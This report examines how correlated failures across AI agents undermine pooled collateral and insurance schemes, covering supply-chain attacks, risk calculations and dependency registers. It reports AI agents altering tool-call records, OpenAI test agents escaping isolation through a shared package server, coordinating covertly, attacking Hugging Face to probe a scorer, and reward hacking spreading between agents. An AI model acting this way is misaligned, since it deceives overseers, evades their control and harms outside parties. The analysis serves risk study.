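# Correlated failures across AI agents and the limits of pooled collateral

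## How pooled collateral works and why it needs independent losses

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose actions and carries them out through other software, for example by sending email, editing databases or buying things. Most agents run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that one company trains and many others build on. The person or company that puts an agent to work is its operator. If the agent does damage, the operator may not have the money to pay for it. One way to address this is collateral (also called a "bond" or "stake"), which is money or assets that the operator pledges in advance and loses if the agent causes a covered loss or breaks a rule.

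Each operator can pledge enough collateral to cover its own agent's worst failure, or many operators can each pledge much less and combine it in a pool, a fund built from members' collateral or premiums that pays the losses of any member. The pool is far cheaper as long as members fail at different times. It saves little if they fail together, and a flaw in a shared model can make all the agents that run on it fail at once.

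Most users harmed by an agent today depend on slower and less certain remedies. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. When Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database in 2025, the refund depended on the chief executive's goodwill. Collateral schemes try to settle such cases by rule. *Quantifying Trust* (2026), for example, proposes a standard for how payments, collateral, claims and reimbursement should work over the life of an agent's job. The standard determines who gets paid after a failure but doesn't change how likely the agent is to fail.

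Many of these schemes rely on slashing, the automatic confiscation of some or all of a stake after a proven breach or fault. Slashing comes from proof-of-stake blockchains, shared ledgers whose maintainers ("validators") lock up money as security for honest record-keeping. Blockchains that slash have usually destroyed the confiscated money, which may deter misconduct but compensates nobody. *STAKESURE* (2024) proposes paying it to the victims instead, which a pool meant to cover losses would need to do.

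### From separate bonds to a shared fund

If every agent is fully bonded, a victim's compensation doesn't depend on how other agents behave. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system fairly close to this model, in which a provider's deposit covers particular side effects of an agent's actions and the provider must specify how to repair them. The drawback is that an operator whose agent could cause a $100,000 loss must lock up $100,000, even if the loss will probably never happen.

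A pool uses that money to back many agents at once, and its members then bear one another's losses. Pooled staking on the Tezos blockchain shows this, though it has nothing to do with AI. In the design that *Canonical LST* (2026) describes, people hold a token that represents a share of a common stake. When the blockchain slashes one validator, the token's exchange rate drops at once, so every holder loses a little.

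### Verifiable Agent Insurance: one reserve, many sessions

In Hua and colleagues' scheme, Verifiable Agent Insurance, the provider (the company that develops and operates the agent) promises that the agent will follow a rule a computer can check, such as "this assistant emails only the people on this list". The provider also sets a payout for each proven violation and deposits a reserve. In their example, the payout is 0.1 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and the reserve is 1 ether. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it by fixed rules, keeps the reserve. The contract also stores a digital fingerprint of the rule, so the provider can't quietly change it later.

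While the agent works, the software around the model logs the tool, inputs and result of every tool call. The provider keeps this log, or trace. After each entry, the user receives a signed fingerprint of the log so far, and the system periodically posts fingerprints to the blockchain. These precautions matter because agents do tamper with records. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the evaluation group METR found that the agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed.

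A user who believes the agent broke the promise files a challenge and posts a small bond. The contract sets the payout aside. The provider then has three days to hand the trace to an independent verifier, who compares it with the fingerprints and runs the rule on it. If the agent broke the rule, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. If it didn't, the payout returns to the reserve and the provider keeps the user's bond. The provider also loses the case if it no longer has the trace or supplies one that doesn't match the fingerprints.

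Hua and colleagues tested the check on three sets of tasks. It caught at least one violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained any, and in 79.8% after they changed some of the agents' software to record permissions and sensitive actions in a structured form. It also raised false alarms in between 6% and 8% of the clean runs. The scheme doesn't cover rules that need interpretation, such as "don't send anything defamatory". The claims that reach the reserve are therefore an imperfect sample of the harm, and any estimate of the reserve needed that is based on past payouts will have the same gaps.

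This is already a pool, even though only one company pays in, because a single reserve backs every session that the promise covers. With a reserve of 1 ether and a payout of 0.1 ether, the reserve can pay the first ten valid claims. The eleventh user wins the case and recovers the bond, but waits in line for the payout until someone adds funds. The provider chooses the size of the reserve. The contract requires only that it initially cover one payout, and the prototype doesn't derive it from expected claims or the number of sessions.

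That may be fine if violations are scattered. But every session runs the same agent, usually with the same model and instructions, so an input that makes it email a stranger in one session has a good chance of doing the same in the next. Hua and colleagues discuss a malicious version, in which a provider who finds a reliable way to induce a violation can trigger it in its own sessions and drain the reserve before real users file claims. An ordinary bug could fill the queue in the same way by accident.

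### AgentCity's stake pool: many operators, one stake

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an economy in which agents with different owners bid for tasks under rules written into smart contracts. An agent that takes on a high-risk task must lock up about 3.76 times the mission's value as collateral, or roughly $376,000 for a $100,000 mission. The stake exceeds the mission's value because cheats aren't always caught and, in the calculation, lose only about a third of their stake when they are. Small operators can't afford this, so the design lets them pool their collateral with one another.

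A manager opens the pool, and members contribute whatever they can. The pool registers the combined stake, which meets the minimum that no member could meet alone. If the system slashes any member's task, all members share the loss according to percentages that the contract records. Members can withdraw once the pool has no active missions.

Ruan and Zhang argue that proportional sharing leaves the slashed agent with most of the loss. Their own pseudocode doesn't support this. It sets a member's percentage by contribution, so a member who supplied 5% of the stake bears 5% of every loss, including the losses its own agent causes. (The pseudocode also updates only the percentage of whoever paid in last. If two members put in $1,000 each, the first stays at 100% and the second gets 50%. An implementer would want to fix that.)

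They concede a more basic weakness. If several pool members work on the same mission and fail at the same time, the correlated failures "could amplify losses beyond the proportional model's assumptions". For example, if one minimum-size stake backed several tasks, three slashings of a third each would nearly empty it. Dividing further losses fairly would not help, because almost no collateral would be left to cover them. They suggest later adding a public reputation for each pool, which would help mission sponsors avoid careless managers but give them little information about a joint failure that hasn't happened yet.

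Dependence can also raise the required stake. The 3.76 figure is based on three redundant checkers, each with an independent chance of noticing a manipulated result. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that checkers running on the same model may make nearly the same mistakes. They calculate that in the worst case, the chance of catching a cheat falls from 0.805 to 0.480, which raises the stake for a $100,000 mission from about $376,000 to about $631,000.

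AgentCity has a separate insurance pool for honest agents that suffer losses. It collects 1% of task payments and half of all slashed stakes. The pool is considered sufficient if its balance exceeds expected claims. In the worked example, twenty missions bring in $2,000 against one expected claim of $500, so the balance is four times the expected claims. That margin comes from the numbers chosen for the example. A pool with a balance one dollar above its expected claims would also pass, and the next calculation shows how often such a pool would run out.

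### What pooling saves when failures are independent

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance per year of causing a single loss of $100,000, and no agent's failure makes another's more or less likely. If every operator posts a full bond, the bonds total 1,000 × $100,000 = $100m.

On average, 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 agents fail in a year, so the expected yearly loss is $1m, or $1,000 per member. Actual losses vary from year to year. Each agent has either zero failures or one in a year, with variance 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. If agents fail independently, these variances add up to 9.9 for the whole pool. The standard deviation is the square root of that, about 3.15 failures, or $315,000.

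To size a pool one needs to know about bad years. The 99.9% loss level is the yearly loss that the pool has only a 0.1% probability of exceeding; finance calls it value at risk at 99.9%. The number of failures here follows the binomial distribution, the same one that counts heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. The chance of more than 20 failures is about 0.15%, which is slightly too high. The chance of more than 21 is about 0.065%. So the level is 21 failures, or $2.1m. (The familiar bell-curve shortcut, the mean plus 3.09 standard deviations, gives just under $2m. It is a little low because the distribution has a longer tail on the right.)

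That comes to $2,100 per member instead of $100,000. Claims will use up about $1,000 of it in an average year, and members have to replace what is gone, but the saving is still large. A pool that holds only its expected claims of $1m would fall short in about 42% of years, even when losses are independent.

Expected shortfall, a companion measure, is the average loss in a given share of the worst cases. For the worst 0.1% of years in this example, it is about $2.2m. The two figures are close because, when failures are independent, higher numbers of failures rapidly become less likely. A year with 25 failures is already very rare, and one with 50 practically never happens.

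The saving comes from the law of large numbers, the theorem that the average of many independent outcomes settles near its expected value as their number grows. The pool's standard deviation grows only with the square root of its membership, so the uncertainty per member shrinks. The same calculation for other sizes of pool gives:

| Members | Expected loss per member | Standard deviation per member | 99.9% loss level per member |
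|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $9,950 | $100,000 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $3,146 | $20,000 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $995 | $5,000 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $315 | $2,100 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $99 | about $1,300 |

All of this assumes a 1% failure rate. If the true rate is 2%, a pool with $2.1m runs short in roughly one year out of three, and adding members makes a shortfall more likely. An error in the estimated failure rate affects every member at once, so it doesn't average out.

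### What the saving depends on

A pool needs many members. A pool of 100 gets most of the gain shown in the table, but in a pool of ten, each member still has to put up $20,000. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer in which frontier AI companies put their own money at risk. There are only a handful of such companies, so they would gain little from averaging their losses. The proposal's other aims, enforcing standards and having members review one another's incidents, don't depend on averaging.

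Losses also have to be bounded. In the example, no agent can cost more than $100,000. If one agent could cause a $50m loss, that agent alone would determine how much the pool must hold. Some losses are so heavy-tailed that their average is infinite, and then pooling can fail even among independent members. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes a useful kind of cap. Each agent gets a tier based on its weakest result in robustness tests, and the tier limits the total penalties on the contracts it may hold at one time. This limits what the agent's operator can owe under those contracts, but the harm to other people could be larger, so a pool that covered the harm itself would need its own limit per claim.

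The remaining condition is limited dependence, and the degree of dependence greatly affects how much collateral the pool needs. Suppose the 1,000 agents come in 100 groups of ten, and each group shares a component that has a 1% chance of failing in a given year and taking all ten agents down with it. The pool now behaves like one with 100 members, each with a potential loss of $1m. Its 99.9% level is $5m, or $5,000 per agent. That is more than twice the figure for independent losses but still a twentieth of a full bond, and most operators would accept it. With groups of 100, the level is $20m. With a single component behind all 1,000 agents, it is $100m, and the pool saves nothing. The expected loss is $1m in every case, so a manager who watches only average claims can't distinguish between them.

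*AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when it simulated how much cash a shared account needs to cover the payments of 1,000 agents. When the agents' spending was independent, the shared account needed 22% of what separate wallets would hold. A correlation of 0.05 raised this to 40%, 0.2 to 64% and 0.5 to 88%. Those percentages don't carry over to damage claims, because the simulated agents spend money on about 30% of days and agents cause serious losses much more rarely. But they suggest that pooling is still worthwhile when losses are weakly dependent, and that its advantage starts to shrink even at low correlations.

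For AI agents, the groups may be very large. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), three foundation-model providers account for over 80% of deployments. In a pool of 1,000 agents with that mix, at least one provider would supply the model for more than 260 members. Not every defect in a model would disable every agent that uses it. The pool's losses would depend on how many agents the defect disabled, which can't be determined from market share.

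### Terms for failures that are not independent

A *common-mode failure* occurs when several agents fail from one shared cause, such as a faulty model update. Modelers represent this with a *common shock*, a single random event that raises the failure probability of many agents at once. If the running example included a common shock, $2.1m would no longer be the 99.9% loss level. *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking* (2026), a study of pooled blockchain stakes, generates joint slashings from shared factors, including common operators, software and cloud providers. In *contagion*, by contrast, the failure passes from one agent to another, for instance when an agent sends its neighbors a corrupted file. Cutting the links between agents can stop contagion, but it does nothing about a flaw that they all already have.

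*Failure correlation*, written ρ, is the correlation between two agents' fail-or-not indicators over the same period. It is 0 for independent agents and 1 for agents that always fail together. Even a small ρ can make joint failures much more common. Two independent agents that each have a 1% chance of failing in a year both fail in one year out of 10,000. At ρ = 0.05, they both fail about six times as often. If every pair of members has some positive correlation, adding members can't reduce the risk per member below a certain level, called the *correlation floor*.

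Insurers speak of *accumulation risk* when one event can hit many policies. They have long experience with it from storms, but *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) argues that a foundation-model fault is a harder case. Conventional reinsurance (insurance for insurers) is built for outside events with a measurable strength, such as hurricanes. A change in a model's behavior can simultaneously affect every company that deployed it, with no outside trigger and no obvious scale of severity.

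*Collateral reuse* means pledging the same asset behind several commitments. Each pledge may look sufficient on its own, but *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking* notes that the combined claims can exceed the pool's assets. The pool then needs a further rule for deciding which claims get paid. *Wrong-way risk* is the risk that collateral loses value in the same event that creates the claims on it. For example, if a pool's members all run one company's model and the pool keeps its reserve in that company's shares, a fault in the model that led to claims would also push down the share price, shrinking the reserve when the pool most needed it.

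## Listing what the agents in a pool share

To find out which members could fail together, a pool's manager needs a dependency register, a list of the outside things each agent relies on. Cyber insurers already keep a similar record of which clients depend on which cloud company. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends the same for agents and notes that nobody systematically tracks how many of them rely on the same models, clouds, tools or data sources. A pool therefore has to track these shared dependencies among its own members.

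### Building the register

One way to start is to follow a typical task from the operator's instruction to the agent's last action and list everything the agent used. The register should give the model's name and version number. The provider and the cloud host need separate entries because operators can reach the same model through different companies; some, for example, run Anthropic's coding agent through Amazon's cloud. The register should also name the fallback provider, which the agent switches to if its usual one goes down.

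Agents in a pool can also share tool protocols, guardrail products and data feeds, which are easier to forget. A tool protocol is the format in which an agent calls outside software. A common one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A guardrail product screens the model's inputs or outputs. Data feeds supply the facts the agent acts on, such as prices.

Operators can fill in most of this from memory, but not the software packages. Packages depend on other packages, and an operator may have installed hundreds without choosing them. A program should generate the package list from the running system.

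Here is a register for five agents. The firms, models and clouds are invented, but the named software is real.

| | Accounting firm | Travel agency | Law firm | Online shop | Software company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | A, v4.1 | B, v7.0 | C, v2.3 | A, v4.0 | Open model, v3.1 |
| Provider | Provider A | Provider B | Provider C | Provider A | None (runs the model itself) |
| Fallback provider | Provider B | Provider A | None | Provider C | Provider A |
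| Cloud host | Cloud X | Cloud Y | Cloud X | Cloud Z | Own servers |
| Tool protocol | MCP | MCP | MCP | Own format | MCP |
| Main agent software | CrewAI | Browser-Use | DSPy | Mem0 | Own code |
| Guardrail product | Own filter | None | Own filter | None | Guardrails |
| Data feeds | Exchange rates | Flight prices | Court records | Supplier catalog | Public code archive |
| Found by scanning the packages | LiteLLM | LiteLLM | LiteLLM | LiteLLM | LiteLLM |

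The last row shows that all five agents contain LiteLLM, an open-source package that lets a program call many companies' models through one interface, although the group looks well mixed in the other rows. None of the five operators chose it. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that CrewAI, Browser-Use, DSPy, Mem0 and Guardrails all depended on it directly in March 2026, when users were downloading it 95 million times a month. The software company wrote its own agent but got LiteLLM through the product it had installed for safety.

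The manager then regroups the table by component, listing the agents that use each one. Two agents use Provider A directly, and a third would switch to it if Provider B went down. Multiplying the number of agents that use a component by the largest payout per agent gives a ceiling on what one failure of that component could cost. Five agents use LiteLLM, so at $100,000 each the ceiling is $500,000, which is the whole pool.

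In a large pool, model providers and clouds will usually have high ceilings. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of deployments, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the cloud services that agents run on. If a pool of 1,000 agents had the same mix, at least 200 would run on one cloud, giving that cloud a ceiling of $20m. These are market-wide figures, though, and a pool of law firms that all bought the same product could be much more concentrated.

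How close a failure comes to its ceiling depends on how it spreads. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* distinguishes three kinds of failure: single points of failure, such as a cloud provider; outside triggers, such as a court ruling, that hit many unconnected deployments; and trouble that arises when agents interact. Single points of failure show up in a register as repeated entries. The other two show up only if the manager has thought to add entries for them, and several of the cases below depended on something that an ordinary register would leave out.

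### Model defects and faulty updates

When a provider changes a model that customers use over the internet, every agent that calls the model can get the new behavior at its next request, without its operator doing anything. Agents with similar tasks then make similar mistakes. Where agents can act without a person's approval, these mistakes become losses, which continue until the provider reverses the change or each operator notices and switches models.

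In 2025, OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable and reversed the change a week later, after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. The same tendency in an agent that approves refunds could produce a series of claims. But the complaints were about conversations, so we can't use the episode to estimate a loss rate for agents that handle money.

In a failure unrelated to AI, the security company CrowdStrike sent a defective file on July 19, 2024, to Windows computers running its software, which loaded the file automatically and crashed the computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million devices had already crashed. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The affected devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. The insurance analytics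 firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, and expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that.

The CrowdStrike outage is good evidence that one supplier can disable a large group faster than anyone can respond, and that the cause may be a security product. It is little evidence of how much harm agents would do, because a crashed computer stops, while an agent with a faulty model may keep working and look healthy. Most of the losses also came from downtime, which a pool wouldn't cover if it pays only for harm done by agents.

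Some faulty updates are hard to notice. LiteLLM (2026) describes one that lasted from July 4 to July 10, 2026. Two versions of the package broke the mechanism that lets Anthropic's coding agent reuse earlier parts of a conversation cheaply when it runs through Amazon's cloud. The answers stayed correct, but daily spending rose two- to threefold for the customers who reported the problem. The operators bore this cost themselves, so a pool that compensates third parties would have owed nothing.

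An outage at a model provider is a simpler event, since the agents stop working. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says the major clouds have a record of short outages and quick recovery, which model providers don't have yet. It also says most application developers keep a backup provider ready, but that doesn't settle whether backups restore the benefits of pooling. An outage costs the pool money mainly if the pool covers missed deadlines or unfinished work.

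### One exploit that works on every copy

All copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. An attacker can therefore try inputs on a private copy until one works and then send it to many operators. Differences in the agents' instructions, permissions and guardrails will stop some of these attacks.

A faulty update causes failures whenever someone happens to release it, but an attacker using this route can wait until many agents are exposed, or until those agents control more money. Past failure rates may therefore look reassuring right up to the attack.

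A shared weakness may lie in a product built on top of the model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a flaw that affected every agent built with Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product, and could have leaked customer records. The weakness may also lie in something nearly every agent uses, such as MCP, or in a tendency that models from different companies share. A register sorted by provider would not show these weaknesses.

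*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that, as of July 2026, attacks that work across the whole technology had been demonstrated but had caused no major loss. Researchers had found most of the documented flaws before anyone exploited them at scale. The report credits this partly to fast patching, since developers rebuild much of the software every few months. This record counts in the pools' favor, but the flaws caught in time were still near misses. A pool manager can learn more from them than from an empty claims history by recording how many members were exposed and how long each took to install the fix.

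### A compromised package: LiteLLM in 2026

Attackers compromised LiteLLM, the package in the table, twice in seven months. Each time, they gained the ability to publish new versions and released one with code that stole passwords and access keys. Systems that automatically install the newest version then installed it. The attackers could use the stolen passwords and keys long after the malicious version was gone.

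On March 24, 2026, two malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned that people could have received them indirectly, through agent frameworks or MCP servers. Users who had kept LiteLLM on an earlier version ("pinned" it) and users who ran the project's official container image, which bundles the program with its packages, were not affected.

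On October 21, LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published another malicious version. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the company had accidentally exposed a master key in May, noticed and removed the file containing it, but never revoked the key. The malicious version stayed on the main public store of Python packages for about two hours. It also reached LiteLLM's container image registries, so installing from container images was no longer safe, as it had been in March, although earlier versions were still clean. If a pool had given members credit for checking signatures, those checks would not have protected it, because the signature came from LiteLLM's own system.

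We don't know exactly how many users either attack hit. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the October version, and Martin puts the number of users believed to be affected in the tens of thousands. But a commenter in the Python forum thread *liteLLM compromised?* pointed out after the March attack that automatic mirrors also download packages, sometimes repeatedly. At March's rate of 95 million downloads a month, LiteLLM would normally have about 260,000 downloads in two hours, but most installations in that window probably received some other version.

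The register should also include the tools that operators use to build and test their agents, even though the agents never call them. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* describes an archive of 433,909 files, with material tied to 2,488 business domains. SOCRadar (2026) found that 95% of the affected organizations were in the stolen data before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. Attackers had already been collecting data for days through Trivy, a security scanner that companies run while they build software. (LiteLLM believes that its own March compromise also began with Trivy.) A manager whose register included LiteLLM but not Trivy would have looked in the wrong place for 95% of the affected organizations.

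These are the clearest cases so far of one component exposing many AI developers at once, but an exposed developer won't necessarily have a claim. Within about four and a half hours of the October upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models the accounts could use. An operator whose login was stolen might face a large bill or lose customer data without its agent having broken any rule. Verifiable Agent Insurance, which pays for violations proven from the agent's log, would probably owe nothing. A pool that covers any harm arising from members' systems could face thousands of claims, some made months later and hard to connect to the package.

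### Court rulings and withdrawn models

Companies can also start to owe more for their agents' behavior at the same time, even when none of the agents has changed. When a court rules against one company, lawyers for other claimants adopt the argument, and soon every company in that jurisdiction owes more for the same behavior, often including work its agents have already done. For example, after Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, a Canadian tribunal made the airline honor it. The sum was small, but customers of any company whose chatbot makes promises could use the same reasoning.

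*Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a worrying precedent from the 1980s, when unexpected shifts in legal doctrine helped bring parts of the US liability and property insurance market close to collapse. To see a pool's exposure to such shifts, a manager needs to record the jurisdiction in which each agent works and the kind of work it does, but not the model it runs on.

The pool's payout terms determine how much a court ruling affects it. If the pool pays a fixed sum for each breach of a rule that a computer can check, a court can't easily change what the pool owes for a breach. If the pool pays whatever a member legally owes, one judgment can raise the cost of every open claim.

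A provider can have a similar effect by withdrawing a model. All the operators that use it must switch or stop, possibly within weeks, and their agents' track records lose much of their value. The immediate losses come from interruptions and hasty replacements. If many operators choose the same replacement, it also has a delayed effect, discussed below.

### False information that many agents read

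Agents that run on different models may still read the same exchange-rate feed or news site. If the feed misplaces a decimal point, each agent can reason correctly and still pay ten times too much. The losses occur at almost the same time, and a second agent that checks the payment against the same feed will approve it. Data resellers make shared sources harder to spot because two feeds with different names may have the same origin, so the register should name the origin of each feed.

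Microsoft's Bing Chat produced a mild version of this in 2023. Users coaxed it into an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot then picked up those posts as context in later conversations, and the persona became easier to bring out, which nobody had planned. The case illustrates the mechanism, but it involved a single chatbot and no measured financial loss, so it doesn't help estimate how often a bad feed would lead to claims.

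### Contagion and the attack on Hugging Face

A false belief also shaped the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Each agent was supposed to be isolated. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another on the server from which they all installed software packages.

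About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to join the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the answers, but they had concluded from a paper about the test that the scorer would also check how they got them. Hundreds of agents were therefore trying to get around a check that, according to METR, OpenAI hadn't implemented.

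The 58% infection rate (700 out of 1,200 agents) probably overstates the rate among typical agents. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring how to cheat, so the 1,200 were probably more receptive than average. The 700 were at most a few percent of all the agents OpenAI launched.

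The incident seems to have combined a common cause with contagion. Impossible tasks and a shared server brought the agents together, and the agents then organized through messages. METR randomly sampled 30 agents from its records and found that nine had received assignments originating with one coordinating agent. METR cautions that its data missed a small part of the activity and that it relied heavily on AI agents, which are often unreliable, to read the very long transcripts.

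The case is limited evidence about insured losses because one company operated all the agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also states that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. A pool of many operators with ordinary commercial agents might never have a similar incident. But the incident raises a practical problem for any pool that caps payouts per agent, because its rules must determine whether 700 agents attacking one company make one claim or 700.

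The register should also include every shared place where an agent can write, including caches, logs and document stores. Most managers would have listed the package server as a place agents read from, but the permissions needed to install packages also let agents leave messages there for each other.

### Experiments on cheating that spreads

Controlled experiments can separate contagion from common causes more cleanly than incidents can. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and agents could pass it only by using a trick that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could still submit correct code or report the fault.

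In the largest setup, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same OpenAI model. Each agent saw the code that six neighbors had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated every time. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

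That comparison depends partly on where cheating happened to spread, so experiments in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw provide stronger causal evidence. Showing an agent one accepted cheat instead of none raised cheating from 9% to 86% in one OpenAI model and from 17% to 58% in another. Rejecting the cheat gave only limited protection. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing them in the record. A pool that sends its members' agents a detailed account of every slashing could therefore teach them the method.

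A warning from an honest agent did reduce the spread. When the honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. (Whether an outbreak dies out or keeps growing depends on a threshold that matters when calculating collateral.)

Vaid found that 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, compared with 7% of agents working alone. This wasn't contagion, because no agent could yet see a teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a single sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence added, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, and with it removed, 4 of 68 team agents did. The list should also include the instruction template, because operators often build agents from the same published one, and a sentence like this could affect all of them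 even if their models, clouds and packages differ.

The percentages may not apply to a pool, because every task was a programming problem with a broken test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and nobody lost money. The spread also had limits, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved to a second problem. Results varied by model too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The finding still relevant to a pool is that a model can cheat far more among other agents than it does alone. A manager who accepts members based on solo tests should at least record whose output each agent reads.

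### How the register goes wrong

**Undisclosed suppliers.** An operator usually knows its vendors but not its vendors' vendors. A company may sell an agent under its own brand without disclosing whose model it runs on, so the operator has to leave that entry blank. Treating each blank entry as a different model is dangerous because 100 agents with unknown models may all run on the same one. The cautious rule is for the manager to treat all the unknowns as one group until members show otherwise. This raises the measured concentration and gives members a reason to press their vendors for an answer.

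**Silent version changes.** A register can list the right models and packages but the wrong versions. Many operators call a model by a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer version, and many install whatever package version is newest. A yearly questionnaire is nearly useless for an event like the October LiteLLM release, because exposure depended on what a system installed during a particular two hours. To find the affected members, the manager needs dated installation records that members were already keeping before the incident. The register should also show who pins versions, since pinning separated exposed users from unexposed ones in both attacks.

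An agent pinned to an old version avoids a malicious release but also misses security fixes, so over time it becomes vulnerable to flaws that everyone else has repaired. A reasonable compromise is to install urgent fixes at once and wait a few days before installing routine updates. If all members wait the same number of days, though, they will still update together.

**Migration to the same new model.** Suppose a pool of 1,000 agents is split evenly among four models, with a maximum payout of $100,000 per agent. If every agent on one model failed, the pool would owe at most $25m. Providers then retire two of the models, and all 500 affected members switch to the same new one, perhaps because it is the best available. A failure of that model could cost the pool up to $50m, even though no one has joined. The new model may also have capabilities the old ones lacked, so the members' past loss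 rates are a poor guide to how it will behave.

The manager can foresee many agents moving to the same new model only by asking members what they plan to switch to. Once the register shows 500 agents on the new model, a defect in that model can already affect all of them.

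## Estimating how often agents fail together

The dependency register shows the most that one shared failure could cost. To size a pool, a manager also needs to know how often such failures happen and how many of the exposed agents fail each time. Insurers would normally estimate both from past claims, but pools of AI agents have hardly any. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers gave many models the same questions and counted how often the models got the same ones wrong.

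For two agents, the calculation needs each agent's probability of failing, p₁ and p₂, and their failure correlation ρ. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the rate at which independent agents would fail together, and the second is the increase due to correlation. When failures are rare, even a small ρ can make the second term larger than the first. On a test where models often err, the first term is larger and ρ matters less.

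The chance that both agents fail can't exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, and this limits ρ. If one agent fails in 1% of years and another in 0.1%, ρ can't exceed about 0.31. At that value, the safer agent fails only in years when the other does too, so even a ρ that looks modest can mean that their failures overlap as much as possible.

### Measurements on language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There, two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.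 Twenty models also rated how well resumes fitted job descriptions, and their errors were again correlated. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two, so a register would have listed them as unrelated.

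Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The chance term is the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would show. Observed agreement is calculated from the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as fairly similar. CAPA is 0 for models that agree no more than expected by chance, and its maximum is 1. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with those from other developers in its group, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. Those models are old now, but the trend gives no reason to expect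 better models to fail more independently.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events on the forecasting site Metaculus. All the questions had already resolved, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models were confident and right. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, almost unchanged.

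A bigger problem is that the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so both models' errors include the same outcome. If two people independently write down random numbers between 10% and 90% as their forecasts, and half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.82. Spiro's figures therefore can't separate the correlation that comes from similarities between the models from the correlation any two forecasters would show, and a manager shouldn't use them as ρ.

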